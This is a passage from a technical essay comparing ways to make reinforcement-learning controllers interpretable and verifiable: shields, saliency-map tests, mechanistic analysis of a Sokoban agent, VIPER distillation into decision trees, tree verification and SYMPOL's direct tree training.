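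This case is favourable because the patient's safety depends on a single number, the concentration. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, note that exact verification is difficult to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. They therefore train the network together with a mathematical certificate of its behaviour, which makes it easier to verify. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, describes a related approach in which the verifier searches for counterexamples and engineers feed them back into training until it finds no more. Both approaches change how engineers build the network, so they are little help with one that already exists.

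### Shields

Engineers who cannot prove that a network is safe can restrict what it is able to do. A shield is a separate component that stops the network from taking unsafe actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one in four steps:

1. Engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. One of their examples is that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds.
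2. They make a coarse model of the environment with a finite number of states. It can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule, but it has to allow for everything the real environment might do.
3. An algorithm treats safety as a game against the environment. It crosses out every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the environment could force the controller into a crossed-out one, and repeats this until nothing changes. From any state that remains, the controller can stay safe indefinitely.
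4. When the network runs, the shield blocks any action that might lead out of the remaining states. It can give the network a list of safe actions to choose from, or wait for the network's choice and replace it only if it is unsafe.

The third step makes the shield look ahead. Alshiekh and his co-authors give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. To put numbers on this, suppose the car travels a whole number of cells per step and can change its speed by at most one before each move. If it brakes as hard as it can from a speed of 3, it moves 2 more cells, then 1, then 0, so it needs 3 free cells to stop. If it has 5 free cells and holds its speed, it moves 3 cells and has only 2 left, but still needs 3 to stop. The shield therefore allows only braking, although neither holding speed nor accelerating would send the car over the edge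 on this move.

A shield works even if no one understands the network. How hard it is to compute depends on the rule and the coarse model, not on the size of the network. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines shields with verification of the network itself.

The weak point is the model in the second step. If the road is icier than the model allows, a car at speed 3 may need 5 or 6 cells, and the guarantee no longer holds. A shield also enforces only the rules someone thought to write down, and keeping a car on the road is much easier to specify than driving considerately.

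Shields also support part of Rudin's argument. The vancomycin condition would make a very simple shield that caps each dose at (C_safe − c)/p, a rule anyone can read and work out by hand. A hospital that added it would be using an inherently interpretable rule to prevent overdoses and leaving the network to decide everything else.

### Saliency maps put to the test

Tests and shields reveal little about why a network acts as it does, so its defenders also need accurate explanations. Saliency maps, the most popular kind, have done badly when tested. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain agents. Of these, 40 went beyond where the agent was "looking" to suggest what it had learned. Only three came with any further experiment.

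The team then tested three such claims on agents that play Atari games. A saliency method usually blurs or masks some pixels and measures how much the network's output changes, but the altered image may be one the game would never show. Atrey and her co-authors instead used a version of the game that let them move objects around. If the agent has learned the concept described in a claim, the saliency should follow the objects that represent that concept when the researchers move them.

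In the first game, Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which had encouraged the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, with the tunnel intact, the saliency on the tunnel weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The saliency seemed to depend on the tunnel's position on the screen.

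The other two claims concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's own character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes altered how much reward the agent earned, typically because it died early, but the saliency on the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but not how much.

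Enemies close to the player also looked more salient to people watching the game. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not confirm this, and when the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlation between distance and saliency was close to zero for all five enemies.

Atrey and her co-authors conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but cannot explain it without other evidence. They studied only two games and one type of agent, so other maps may be more reliable. Their survey is stronger evidence, because it shows that researchers had rarely checked the explanations they drew from saliency maps. It also supports Rudin's complaint that users cannot tell when an explanation is wrong.

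Later researchers have applied the same method inside the network, changing something there and checking the prediction. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) cites Atrey and her co-authors to explain why it does not use saliency maps.

### Finding a plan inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network computes from its internal activity and parameters. It is the best answer to the objection that explanations can be unfaithful to the network, because it doesn't rely on a second model whose outputs might differ from the network's. Researchers identify an internal quantity, state what it represents, change it, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

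Bush and his co-authors asked whether an agent that plays Sokoban had learned to plan. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game or any method of planning.

The researchers started with linear probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect a concept in a network's activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes did far better than similar probes that were given only the board, which suggests that the network had computed the answers itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from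 boxes to targets. These routes improved if the agent had to wait a few steps before moving.

But a network can contain information that it never uses, so the team also tried to change the plan. They designed puzzles with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activity for squares on the short route, and the appropriate direction to the activity for the first square of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

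Steering the agent's own path worked in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the three layers the team changed, compared with 28% to 34% for random directions of similar size. Steering a box was harder. It worked in 56%, 73% and 81% of cases in the three layers, compared with 32%, 31% and 4% for random directions. A few successful demonstrations would therefore prove very little, because disturbing a network arbitrarily can produce the predicted behaviour nearly a third of the time.

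Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further with a network of the same design. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. They could read the plan directly from individual channels, without probes. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. They classed 59 of the channels as carrying the plan. Erasing what these channels carried over from one step to the next cut the share of puzzles solved by 58%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 11%. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels cut it by 41%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels erased.

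The parameters that connect these channels show how the network builds a plan. It extends routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits a wall, a negative value travels back along it and erases the last few moves, so another route can take over. If two routes compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

This account led to predictions that nobody could have made from the network's score. The network does not represent the length of a route, and it selects short routes only because they join up first. Taufeeque and his co-authors used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They also made the parameters that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, which enabled an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 one. To run the network on the larger board, however, they had to replace its final stage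 with a simpler one. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks trained from different starting points, so a retrained network may not need an entirely new analysis.

Other agents provide similar evidence. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) reports that researchers have found that the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, represents the best move several turns ahead, and that in some positions the network's choice depends on this representation.

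Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, probed three driving models, two trained to imitate recorded traffic and one trained by reinforcement learning. For two of the models, they examined what the network represented in the seconds before a simulated collision. The signal for the vehicle it was about to hit became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. Both models scored reasonably well overall, and the reinforcement learning model covered 99% of the distance to its goals, so the usual scores barely showed the problem.

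The team then altered each model's internal prediction of where another vehicle was going. The model's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64, or a little over 60% for each model. The researchers used a probe to measure these changes in the plan, and did not report whether the cars would have driven differently. The result is weaker than the one for Sokoban, but the task is much closer to high-stakes control.

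### What a mechanistic analysis leaves unexplained

Taufeeque and his co-authors say they "partially" reverse-engineered their network, and they could not interpret 21 of its 96 channels. Changing the box channels changed the agent's action in 86% of cases. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement did so in only 53%, partly because the latter have no effect while the agent is pushing a box. Rudin's complaint about an explanation that is right 90% of the time therefore still applies, though the researchers have measured how often theirs fails and can partly explain why.

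Rudin also argued that a completely faithful explanation would be the original model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability in a sense accept this. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, point out that a list of all the weights and calculations in part of a network would be accurate, but researchers would learn much less from it than from an account of how that part does its job. Any such account leaves out details that may matter in the one situation that causes an accident.

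A successful intervention can also mislead. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) cites evidence that changing an internal quantity may alter the output through a pathway unrelated to the intended concept. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) cites a comparison in which conclusions about the same model changed depending on which activity researchers replaced, what they replaced it with and what they measured. Its own experiments therefore use six different interventions.

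Correctly identifying a network's mechanism doesn't guarantee that the network will behave safely. Knowing how the Sokoban agent extends a route, for example, doesn't show that it will never push a box into a corner. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that an analysis may find one cause of a behaviour and miss others, and that finding a mechanism doesn't automatically give people reliable control over it. The review also says that the work takes much longer on large models and complicated behaviour. Even in Sokoban, which has simple rules, no hidden information and no chance events, it took several teams to reach a partial account of one small network.

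AI may reduce the labour of explaining a network. Du and Chung gave a group of six AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the question Bush and his co-authors had asked about it, but withheld the earlier findings and internet access. On average, the agents rediscovered 76% of the findings. They were better at identifying what the network represents than at showing by intervention that it uses those representations, and they missed that it plans from both ends. Newer models will probably do better, but for now causal evidence, which separates this kind of explanation from a saliency map, is the hardest part to automate.

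## The case for training a network and deploying a tree copied from it

Engineers can train a network, distill it into a decision tree, and deploy only the tree. Nobody then has to do the work of explaining the network, because it never makes a decision that matters. There is also no fidelity gap between the explanation and the deployed policy, because the tree serves as both.

In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train trees for teams of agents. They intend from the start to deploy the trees instead of the networks, so they judge them by the trees' own performance.

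A team that wants a tree could also train one directly. Bastani and colleagues start with a network because they think networks outperform simpler models mainly by being easier to train, not by representing better policies. If they are right, there may be a good small tree that is hard to find by trial and error but easier to find by copying a network. They had some evidence for this in 2018. On the cart-and-pole task, an older method that trained a tree directly reached a return of 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice episodes, while their tree copied from a network reached the full 200. Direct training has improved a great deal since then.

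### Why copying recorded runs can fail

The simplest way to copy a network is behaviour cloning, which records the states the network reaches and the actions it takes, then fits a tree to them. Because the recordings contain only those states, a mistake by the tree may lead to a state it wasn't trained on, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

This is why the loss over an episode of T steps can grow with εT², where ε is the student's error rate measured only in the states the teacher visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give this bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, for rewards between 0 and 1 per step. The loss can grow with the square of T because a longer episode gives the student more chances to make a first mistake and more reward to lose afterwards. Suppose a student errs once in 1,000 steps, and its first mistake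 forfeits the reward for that step and every later one. It loses about 19 steps' worth of reward on average over 200 steps, and about 71 over 400 steps, nearly four times as much.

Ross and his co-authors proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It fits a first student to the teacher's recordings and then lets the student act. For every state the student reaches, it looks up what the teacher would have done, adds the answer to the data, and fits a new student to everything collected so far. After several rounds, the data include the kinds of trouble that students get into and the teacher's way out of them. Apart from a small constant, the bound becomes

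J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ uεT

Here ε is the error rate in the states the student visits, and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake never loses more than five steps' worth of reward, a student that errs once in 1,000 steps loses at most about one step's worth over 200 steps. But if a mistake drops the pole, even the teacher cannot recover, so u can be as large as T and the bound again grows with the square of T.

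DAgger needs a teacher that can give an action for any state on demand. This is a burden for a human expert but easy for a trained network, so DAgger suits distillation.

More recent theory is more favourable to training on recorded runs. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that behaviour cloning of a deterministic teacher loses return at most in proportion to T when it uses a different training objective, the logarithmic loss. Their main results assume that the student can represent the teacher's policy exactly. A large network copying another network may meet that condition, but a tree with a handful of leaves usually won't. Foster and colleagues leave a thorough study of such mismatches to others.

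### How VIPER works

Bastani and his co-authors adapted DAgger to decision trees in an algorithm called VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction). It uses the teacher's Q-function as well as the teacher's actions. Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the teacher, while V*(s) is the return from following the teacher from s.

1. Run the current tree for several episodes and record the states it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the teacher acts instead.
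2. Label each state with the action the teacher would take there.
3. Add the labelled states to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from the data, picking each state with a probability proportional to V*(s) − minₐ Q*(s, a).
5. Fit a tree to the training set with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one test at a time and chooses the test that best separates the actions.
6. Go back to step 1 with the new tree. After the last round, compare all the trees and keep the best.

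The weight in step 4 is how much value is lost by taking the worst action in that state instead of the best. In the grid world described earlier, every action in the goal cell is equally good, so the goal has a weight of 0. In the top-right cell, V* is 99 and the worst action, going left, is worth about 97, so the weight is about 2. The bad imitation in that example failed because it copied the teacher's meaningless "left" in the goal. VIPER would leave the goal out of its training set, and CART would then find the optimal tree, "right if x ≤ 1, otherwise down".

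The weighting also produced much smaller trees on Atari Pong, where the team ran 80 rounds of ten episodes each. The smallest VIPER tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes, while the smallest from ordinary DAgger had 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, the sizes were 127 and 3,459 nodes.

When a teacher has no Q-function and gives only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability in place of the Q-value. A state then gets a large weight if the teacher almost never takes one of the actions there, even if that action would do little harm.

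Bastani and his co-authors prove a theorem for the weighted method, but it assumes a convex loss. Fitting a tree does not satisfy that assumption, so VIPER has no guarantee, and they describe it as a heuristic. Anyone who deploys a VIPER tree has to rely on testing or on proofs about that particular tree.

If engineers distil each tree for a team of agents while the other agents are still networks, the tree learns to work with teammates that will not be there after deployment. Milani and colleagues therefore run all the trees together when collecting data. They also discard examples in which too few of the trees would choose the right action, because one agent's correct choice may achieve little if the others choose wrongly. On three simulated tasks, with trees at most six tests deep, the agents coordinated better than when each tree was distilled separately.

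### What the VIPER team proved about its trees

The team extracted trees for three tasks and tried to prove something about each. All three earned a perfect score in ordinary testing.

| Task | Tree size | What the team proved | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for the first ten steps | Linear approximation of the physics |
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes | The player never loses, after a repair | Simplified game with known rules |
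| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | How far each of five states can shift before the action changes | Says nothing about winning |

Ten steps of cart-pole last about a fifth of a second at the usual rate of 50 steps per second. The ten-step limit and the linear approximation made the problem manageable for Z3, a general-purpose solver, which finished in 1.5 seconds.

The toy Pong result is the most impressive of the three because it has no time limit. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen and loses if the ball gets past it. The team set out to prove that a ball starting in the top half always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same reasoning applies to the next 40 steps, and so on forever.

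At first the proof failed. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The tree had earned the maximum return over 50 test games despite this fault. The original network did not have the fault, so copying had introduced it. The researchers saw that the tree took a clearly poor action in one region, so they added a test at the top to override it, and the proof then succeeded. Lengthening the paddle slightly also worked. Each check took under five seconds. The repair is good evidence for deploying a tree, since changing a network's behaviour in one region without disturbing it elsewhere is much harder.

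The team had no model of how Atari Pong worked, so it could not prove that the tree would win. The teacher took the screen as input, while the tree used seven numbers extracted from it, such as the ball's position and speed. The proof does not cover that extraction.

The teacher also doesn't have to be a network. Bastani and his co-authors wanted a cart-pole controller that would settle upright, but neither their network nor the tree copied from it did. They switched to a teacher from classical control theory and extracted a three-node tree with a linear formula at each leaf. They then used a more accurate approximation of the physics to prove that this tree's controller settles from any state close enough to upright.

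### Checking trees over longer periods

A controller that is safe at every time step can still be unsafe between steps. For example, a drone might leave its permitted corridor and return before the next reading. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, were the first to verify that tree controllers are safe between steps as well. Their method follows a set of possible states forward in time. When one of the tree's tests is true for only part of the set, the method splits the set and follows each part under its own action. If the sets eventually stop reaching new states, the result holds for all future time.

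One of Schilling and colleagues' trees, distilled with VIPER, balances a pole on a cart using two tests. It pushes the cart left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 or its angular velocity is at most −0.201, and right otherwise. They proved that the pole stays close to upright indefinitely. The proof doesn't cover the cart's position, but reading the tree shows that it never checks that position, so it cannot respond if the cart drifts towards the end of its track.

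They also took under seven minutes to verify a 177-node tree that flies a simulated quadrotor along a corridor. An earlier team had verified the network it was copied from, but had to split the starting states into 16 groups, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes. The tree was trained by plain behaviour cloning on only 500 examples. That method has weak guarantees, but in this case the proof made up for them.

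Trees are not easier to verify in every respect. Networks usually give similar actions in similar states, while a tree can switch actions abruptly, which forces the verifier to split its sets of states. Schilling and his co-authors found that the number of splits mattered more than the size of the tree. They also proved that verification over unlimited time is undecidable in general, even with very simple physics, so no method can work for every tree. Their own method failed in a preliminary attempt on a harder cart-pole task in which the pole starts hanging down.

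Other researchers verify tree ensembles, which add up the scores of several trees to choose an action. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* adapted a verification method for neural policies to these ensembles. Schubert and Höller, in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, then cut the verification time for one policy of 20 trees from 3,153 seconds to 138. An ensemble can still be checked by machine, but it loses most of the advantage of being readable, because a person could hardly work through 20 trees for every decision.

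The newest results are less favourable to distillation. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) used VIPER to extract 21 trees for the cart-pole task, with leaf limits ranging from 2 to 128. The three trees with the highest returns passed a ten-step check like the one in 2018, but the verifier could not prove any of the 21 safe for 200 steps. For 20 of them, the team found actual starting states from which the pole fell or the cart left its track. One tree with a near-perfect average return failed from only 12 of 100 million starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly miss the failures.

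The two sets of cart-pole results are compatible because Schilling and his co-authors proved a narrower property, about the pole's angle, for one tree. Distillation can produce a tree that is provably safe in that sense, but not reliably. The problem also affects directly trained trees, since the verifier could not prove that three with high returns were safe for 200 steps.

König and colleagues use such failures to improve the tree. They trace each one back to earlier states and start half of the new practice episodes there. They tested this on directly trained trees. For a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that provably reaches the top in time from every permitted start, compared with 46 when training ignored the failures. On cart-pole, the average number of provably safe steps rose from 64 to at least 93, but the average return fell from 496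 to 423 out of 500. The method does not depend on how the tree was first trained, so engineers could use it to repair a distilled tree, although the result would no longer be a pure copy because the repair trains the tree on return.

### When the teacher is needlessly complicated

A task often has several optimal policies, and some need much larger trees than others. The teacher network's training does not favor policies that fit in a small tree.

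Suppose a robot moves along a corridor, choosing at each obstacle to go left, right or straight on, and a collision ends the episode. Nine times out of ten, the obstacle is directly ahead and the robot can pass on either side. The rest of the time, there are obstacles on both sides with a gap between them, and the robot has to go straight on. A perfect policy needs only one test, "if there is a gap ahead, go straight on; otherwise go left".

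The teacher is also perfect, but it passes obstacles on the left when the robot is in the left half of the corridor and on the right when it is in the right half. A tree needs two tests to copy this policy exactly. A student limited to one test will match the teacher most often by checking which half the robot is in. If the robot is equally often in each half, this student agrees with the teacher 90% of the time, but it crashes at every gap and has a 35% chance of passing ten obstacles. The perfect one-test tree agrees with the teacher 55% of the time, so an imitator would reject it.

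VIPER's weights do not help here, because the worst action in both situations is a collision, and the value lost is the same. Letting the student act does not help either, since it keeps meeting the same mixture of obstacles. Bastani et al. start from a better measure, V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s)), which is the value lost by taking the student's action. By that measure, left and right are equally good and the perfect tree scores best. Bastani et al. then replace this measure with the value lost by taking the worst action, which fits their theory and lets them use CART unchanged but discards the information that the student needs.

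Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, make this objection to imitation in general. They calculated the best possible tree of a given size for a range of small tasks and found that VIPER's trees of the same size performed worse. A small tree often cannot represent the teacher's policy, and it wastes some of its few tests on states it will never reach once deployed. This is likely with VIPER because its data still include states from the teacher's own runs and from every discarded tree. Topin and colleagues also report smaller trees and higher rewards from learning a tree policy without copying an expert. Demirović, Schilling and Lukina (2024), in *In Search of Trees*, add that an accurate teacher may be hard to obtain.

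Supporters of distillation can reply that it works reliably in practice. VIPER matched its teacher on all three original tasks, and Schilling and his co-authors used it routinely to obtain small trees for three standard control problems. A slightly larger tree may also avoid the harm. In the corridor, adding a second test lets the student copy the teacher perfectly, and a tree with two tests is still easy to read.

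This reply is fair for average return on simple tasks, although only three of the 21 trees that König and his co-authors extracted averaged at least 490 out of 500, and it is much weaker for rare failures. It is stronger against the method of Vos and Verwer, which needs a complete list of states and the probability of every transition, and can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. VIPER needs only a teacher and a simulator. Engineers who don't have those states and probabilities for a road or a patient cannot calculate the best tree, so they must either copy a network or train a tree by trial and error.

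## Whether a directly trained tree removes the fidelity gap

Researchers who train trees directly by trial and error often claim that their trees are more faithful than trees distilled from a neural network, because there is no network whose behaviour the tree could fail to match. Marton and colleagues, for example, write that direct optimisation with their method, SYMPOL, guarantees an exact match between the explanation and the learned policy. SYMPOL's trees have no fidelity gap because the tree is the policy that acts, but the same is true of a distilled tree once someone deploys it in place of the network.

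### How a surrogate drifts away from the network

The earlier example of a vehicle over 50 steps follows a general rule. If a surrogate tree agrees with the network at a fraction p of steps, and each step is independent of the others, the chance that it matches the network throughout an episode of T steps is

p^T

If the tree agrees with the network on 90% of steps, it matches a whole 20-step episode about 12% of the time. With 99% agreement, it matches a 100-step episode about 37% of the time. To have a 90% chance of matching all 100 steps, it would need 99.9% agreement.

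These figures apply when someone uses the tree to forecast a whole episode. An operator who uses the tree after each step to explain the network's last action gets a wrong explanation 10% of the time, regardless of the episode's length.

Real mismatches tend to cluster because consecutive states are similar, so a tree that disagrees with the network at one step will often disagree at the next. A tree that agrees with the network on 90% of steps can match it perfectly in 90% of episodes, if all the mismatches fall in the remaining tenth. The same agreement rate can also mean that the tree never matches a whole episode, if the mismatches occur in a situation that every episode passes through, such as the final approach to a landing pad.

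The formula also treats every mismatch as equally serious. Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, copied networks into trees whose tests are short non-linear formulas. On MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, one tree disagreed with the network in about 8% of states and still reached the top in 99.8% of episodes. On LunarLander, they compared trees up to six tests deep that they had trained on two kinds of data:

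| Training data for the tree | Agreement with the network | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| States as they occurred in the network's episodes | 81.7% | 48% |
| Roughly equal numbers of states for each action | 71.5% | 93% |

The second tree flew better than the first but matched the network's actions less closely. Rare actions probably matter a lot in landing, and the balanced data gave the second tree more examples of them. A high return therefore doesn't show that a surrogate explains the network well. Someone who used the second tree to explain the network would get more than a quarter of the network's actions wrong, even though the tree and the network land about equally often.

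When actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, two controllers almost never choose the same value, so fidelity is measured by how far apart their actions are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some seemingly benign settings, the copy's error when it acts exceeds its error on the expert's own states by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. This is a worst-case result, but it means that a close fit on recorded data guarantees little about the accuracy of a long forecast.

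### How SYMPOL trains a tree

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the result, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that helps. This doesn't work on an ordinary decision tree, because moving a threshold slightly usually changes no action, so the slope is zero. When an action does change, it changes abruptly.

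SYMPOL gets round this by writing the tree as arithmetic. Each test gives a 1 or a 0. For each leaf, the method multiplies together the outcomes required to reach it, so the product is 1 for the leaf that the state reaches and 0 for every other leaf. The policy is then

π(s) = Σ over leaves of (action at the leaf) × (1 if s reaches the leaf, otherwise 0)

For the one-test tree in the grid world, let S be 1 if x is greater than 1 and 0 otherwise. The policy is S × "down" + (1 − S) × "right", which is the same tree in another notation.

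To calculate S, SYMPOL subtracts the threshold from the feature, applies the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and rounds the result to 0 or 1. Suppose the threshold is wrongly set at 2 during training. In the top-right cell, where x is 1.5, σ(1.5 − 2) is about 0.38. This rounds to 0, so the tree chooses "right" and the agent runs into the wall.

Rounding makes the test hard, but it also flattens the slope to zero. SYMPOL therefore uses a "straight-through" gradient. When the algorithm works backwards from the result to the parameters, it ignores the rounding step and uses the slope of the logistic function, which is about 0.24 at this point. If training shows that "down" would have been better in the top-right cell, this slope leads the algorithm to lower the threshold. Once the threshold falls below 1.5, S becomes 1 and the agent goes down. The agent always acts on a hard tree, and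 the algorithm uses the smooth logistic slope only to calculate updates.

SYMPOL chooses the feature for each test in a similar way. Every test stores a weight and a threshold for every feature, but the tree uses only the feature with the largest weight and that feature's threshold. LunarLander has eight features, so a tree of depth 7, with its 127 tests, stores 1,016 weights and 1,016 thresholds. The other weights and thresholds let the training algorithm switch a test from, say, speed to height without rebuilding the tree.

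Afterwards, the method prunes tests with only one possible outcome. For instance, a state that has already passed the test x ≤ 0.5 will always pass x ≤ 0.6. On LunarLander, pruning left an average of 55 of the 255 nodes without changing any action.

### The objective, the critic and growing batches

The updates come from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training neural policies. During training, each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the agent samples from them. For each action it took, PPO estimates the advantage A, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. It then adjusts the policy to increase the average of

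min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a good action had a probability of 0.5 under the old policy, the objective stops improving once the probability reaches 0.6. This discourages large changes to the policy based on a single batch of experience.

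PPO needs a second model, called the critic, to estimate advantages. The critic predicts the return from each state, and SYMPOL uses a neural network for it. The critic never chooses an action and isn't needed after training, so it doesn't make the deployed policy harder to read. But it is essential during training. When Marton and his co-authors gave the critic the same tree structure as the policy, the average score over five control tasks fell from 0.99 to 0.08, on a scale from poor to best performance.

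Trees are also less stable to train than networks, because a change to a test near the top can send many states down a different path. To make training more stable, SYMPOL collects more experience as training goes on. It doubles the number of steps between updates in stages, up to 128 times the original number, and enlarges the gradient batches at the same rate. Small batches early on allow quick, noisy exploration, and larger ones later make the updates steadier. The score was 0.60 with a fixed number of steps between updates and 0.37 with a fixed batch size. Weight decay gave a smaller gain by keeping the feature weights and leaf values small, so that training can still change which feature a node tests. Without it, the score was 0.87.

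The earlier paper *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) also keeps its tree hard while it acts and trains it with approximate gradients. In one example, a test gives 0.95 for the left branch and 0.05 for the right, and the method converts these to 1 and 0 before the tree acts. The tree's leaves hold small linear formulas instead of fixed actions, which suits steering and acceleration but gives people more to read.

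### The price of an approximate gradient

Straight-through estimation trains the tree using the gradient of a slightly different function from the tree that chooses the actions. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) argues that this mismatch hampers training, especially in reinforcement learning, where errors can accumulate over many updates.

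To illustrate the problem, they copied every parameter of a known tree that predicts numbers into a student, except the two weights in its top test, and then trained the student to recover those two. With the straight-through gradient, the student converged on the wrong weights. With their own method, which blends the two best-matching leaves during training and later returns to one, it moved steadily towards the right ones. The straight-through version let every leaf influence the top test, including leaves far from the example's path. The experiment used a prediction task with oblique tests and applied the approximation at a different point from SYMPOL, so it shows a weakness of the technique but doesn't measure how much SYMPOL loses.

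For tasks with a fixed list of actions, Panda and colleagues avoid the approximation by building a neural network that computes exactly what an oblique tree computes. The network scores each leaf by adding up the margins of all the tests in the tree, where a margin is how far the state lies from a test's threshold, and subtracting the margins of the tests on the leaf's path that the state fails. The leaf that the state reaches has no failed tests on its path, so it always has the highest score. Ordinary gradient descent can train this network, and each of its trainable weights is also a weight in the tree.

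The construction shows that a network and a tree can represent the same policy, so a tree can describe this network with no fidelity gap. But the tree's tests are oblique, meaning each one may combine every feature, so the tree is harder for a person to read than one of SYMPOL's.

This criticism is compatible with Marton and colleagues' claim that SYMPOL loses no information. If the approximate gradient leads training to a poor tree, the loss in performance comes from training, not from conversion. One small conversion may remain, because the leaves hold probabilities during training. Engineers who deploy only the most likely action at each leaf change the policy slightly.

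### Soft trees and what hardening does to them

An older way to train a tree by gradient descent is to soften it first. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced each yes/no test with

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ)))

Here β·x is a weighted sum of all the features, φ is a threshold and α sets how sharp the test is. If μ is 0.7, the state goes 70% down one branch and 30% down the other. The output is a blend of all the leaves, weighted by how much of the state reaches each one. The function is smooth everywhere, so its gradients are exact.

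Silva and his co-authors also examined which training algorithm suits such a tree. They tested a tree whose leaves were already correct on a chain of four states, where the best threshold is 2.5. The updates from Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, vanished at five thresholds, only one of which was correct. The updates from policy gradients, the family that includes PPO, vanished at only one threshold, about 2.47. They therefore trained their trees with policy gradients, as SYMPOL does.

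A soft tree is hard to read because every test involves every feature and every state follows every path. To make it readable, Silva and colleagues harden it after training. At each test, they keep only the feature with the largest weight, rescale the threshold to match, and replace the blend of the two branches with a yes/no answer. At each leaf, they keep only the most likely action.

A soft tree that Marton and colleagues print for the cart-and-pole task shows how much this can discard. Its top test is

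σ(−1.14 × position − 0.30 × velocity + 0.94 × angle + 0.11 × angular velocity + 0.99)

The largest weight is 0.94, so the hardening rule keeps only the pole's angle and tests whether it is greater than −0.99/0.94, or about −1.05 radians. An episode ends when the pole leans by about 0.2 radians, so the test always passes and half of the hardened tree is never used. If the rule chose the weight with the largest absolute value, it would keep the cart's position instead. No single feature can replace the soft test, because that test depended on a combination of features.

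Results after hardening vary widely. Silva and colleagues' soft tree scored 500 on the cart-and-pole task and 499.5 after hardening, but on LunarLander the score fell from 97.9 to −88. When Marton and colleagues hardened their own soft trees, the cart-and-pole score dropped from 500 to 128. Silva and colleagues reported the best designs from a search over tree sizes, which may explain part of the difference between the two cart-and-pole results. These drops are hard to predict during training because the soft tree's score stays high until hardening.

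### What the conversion-loss figures measure

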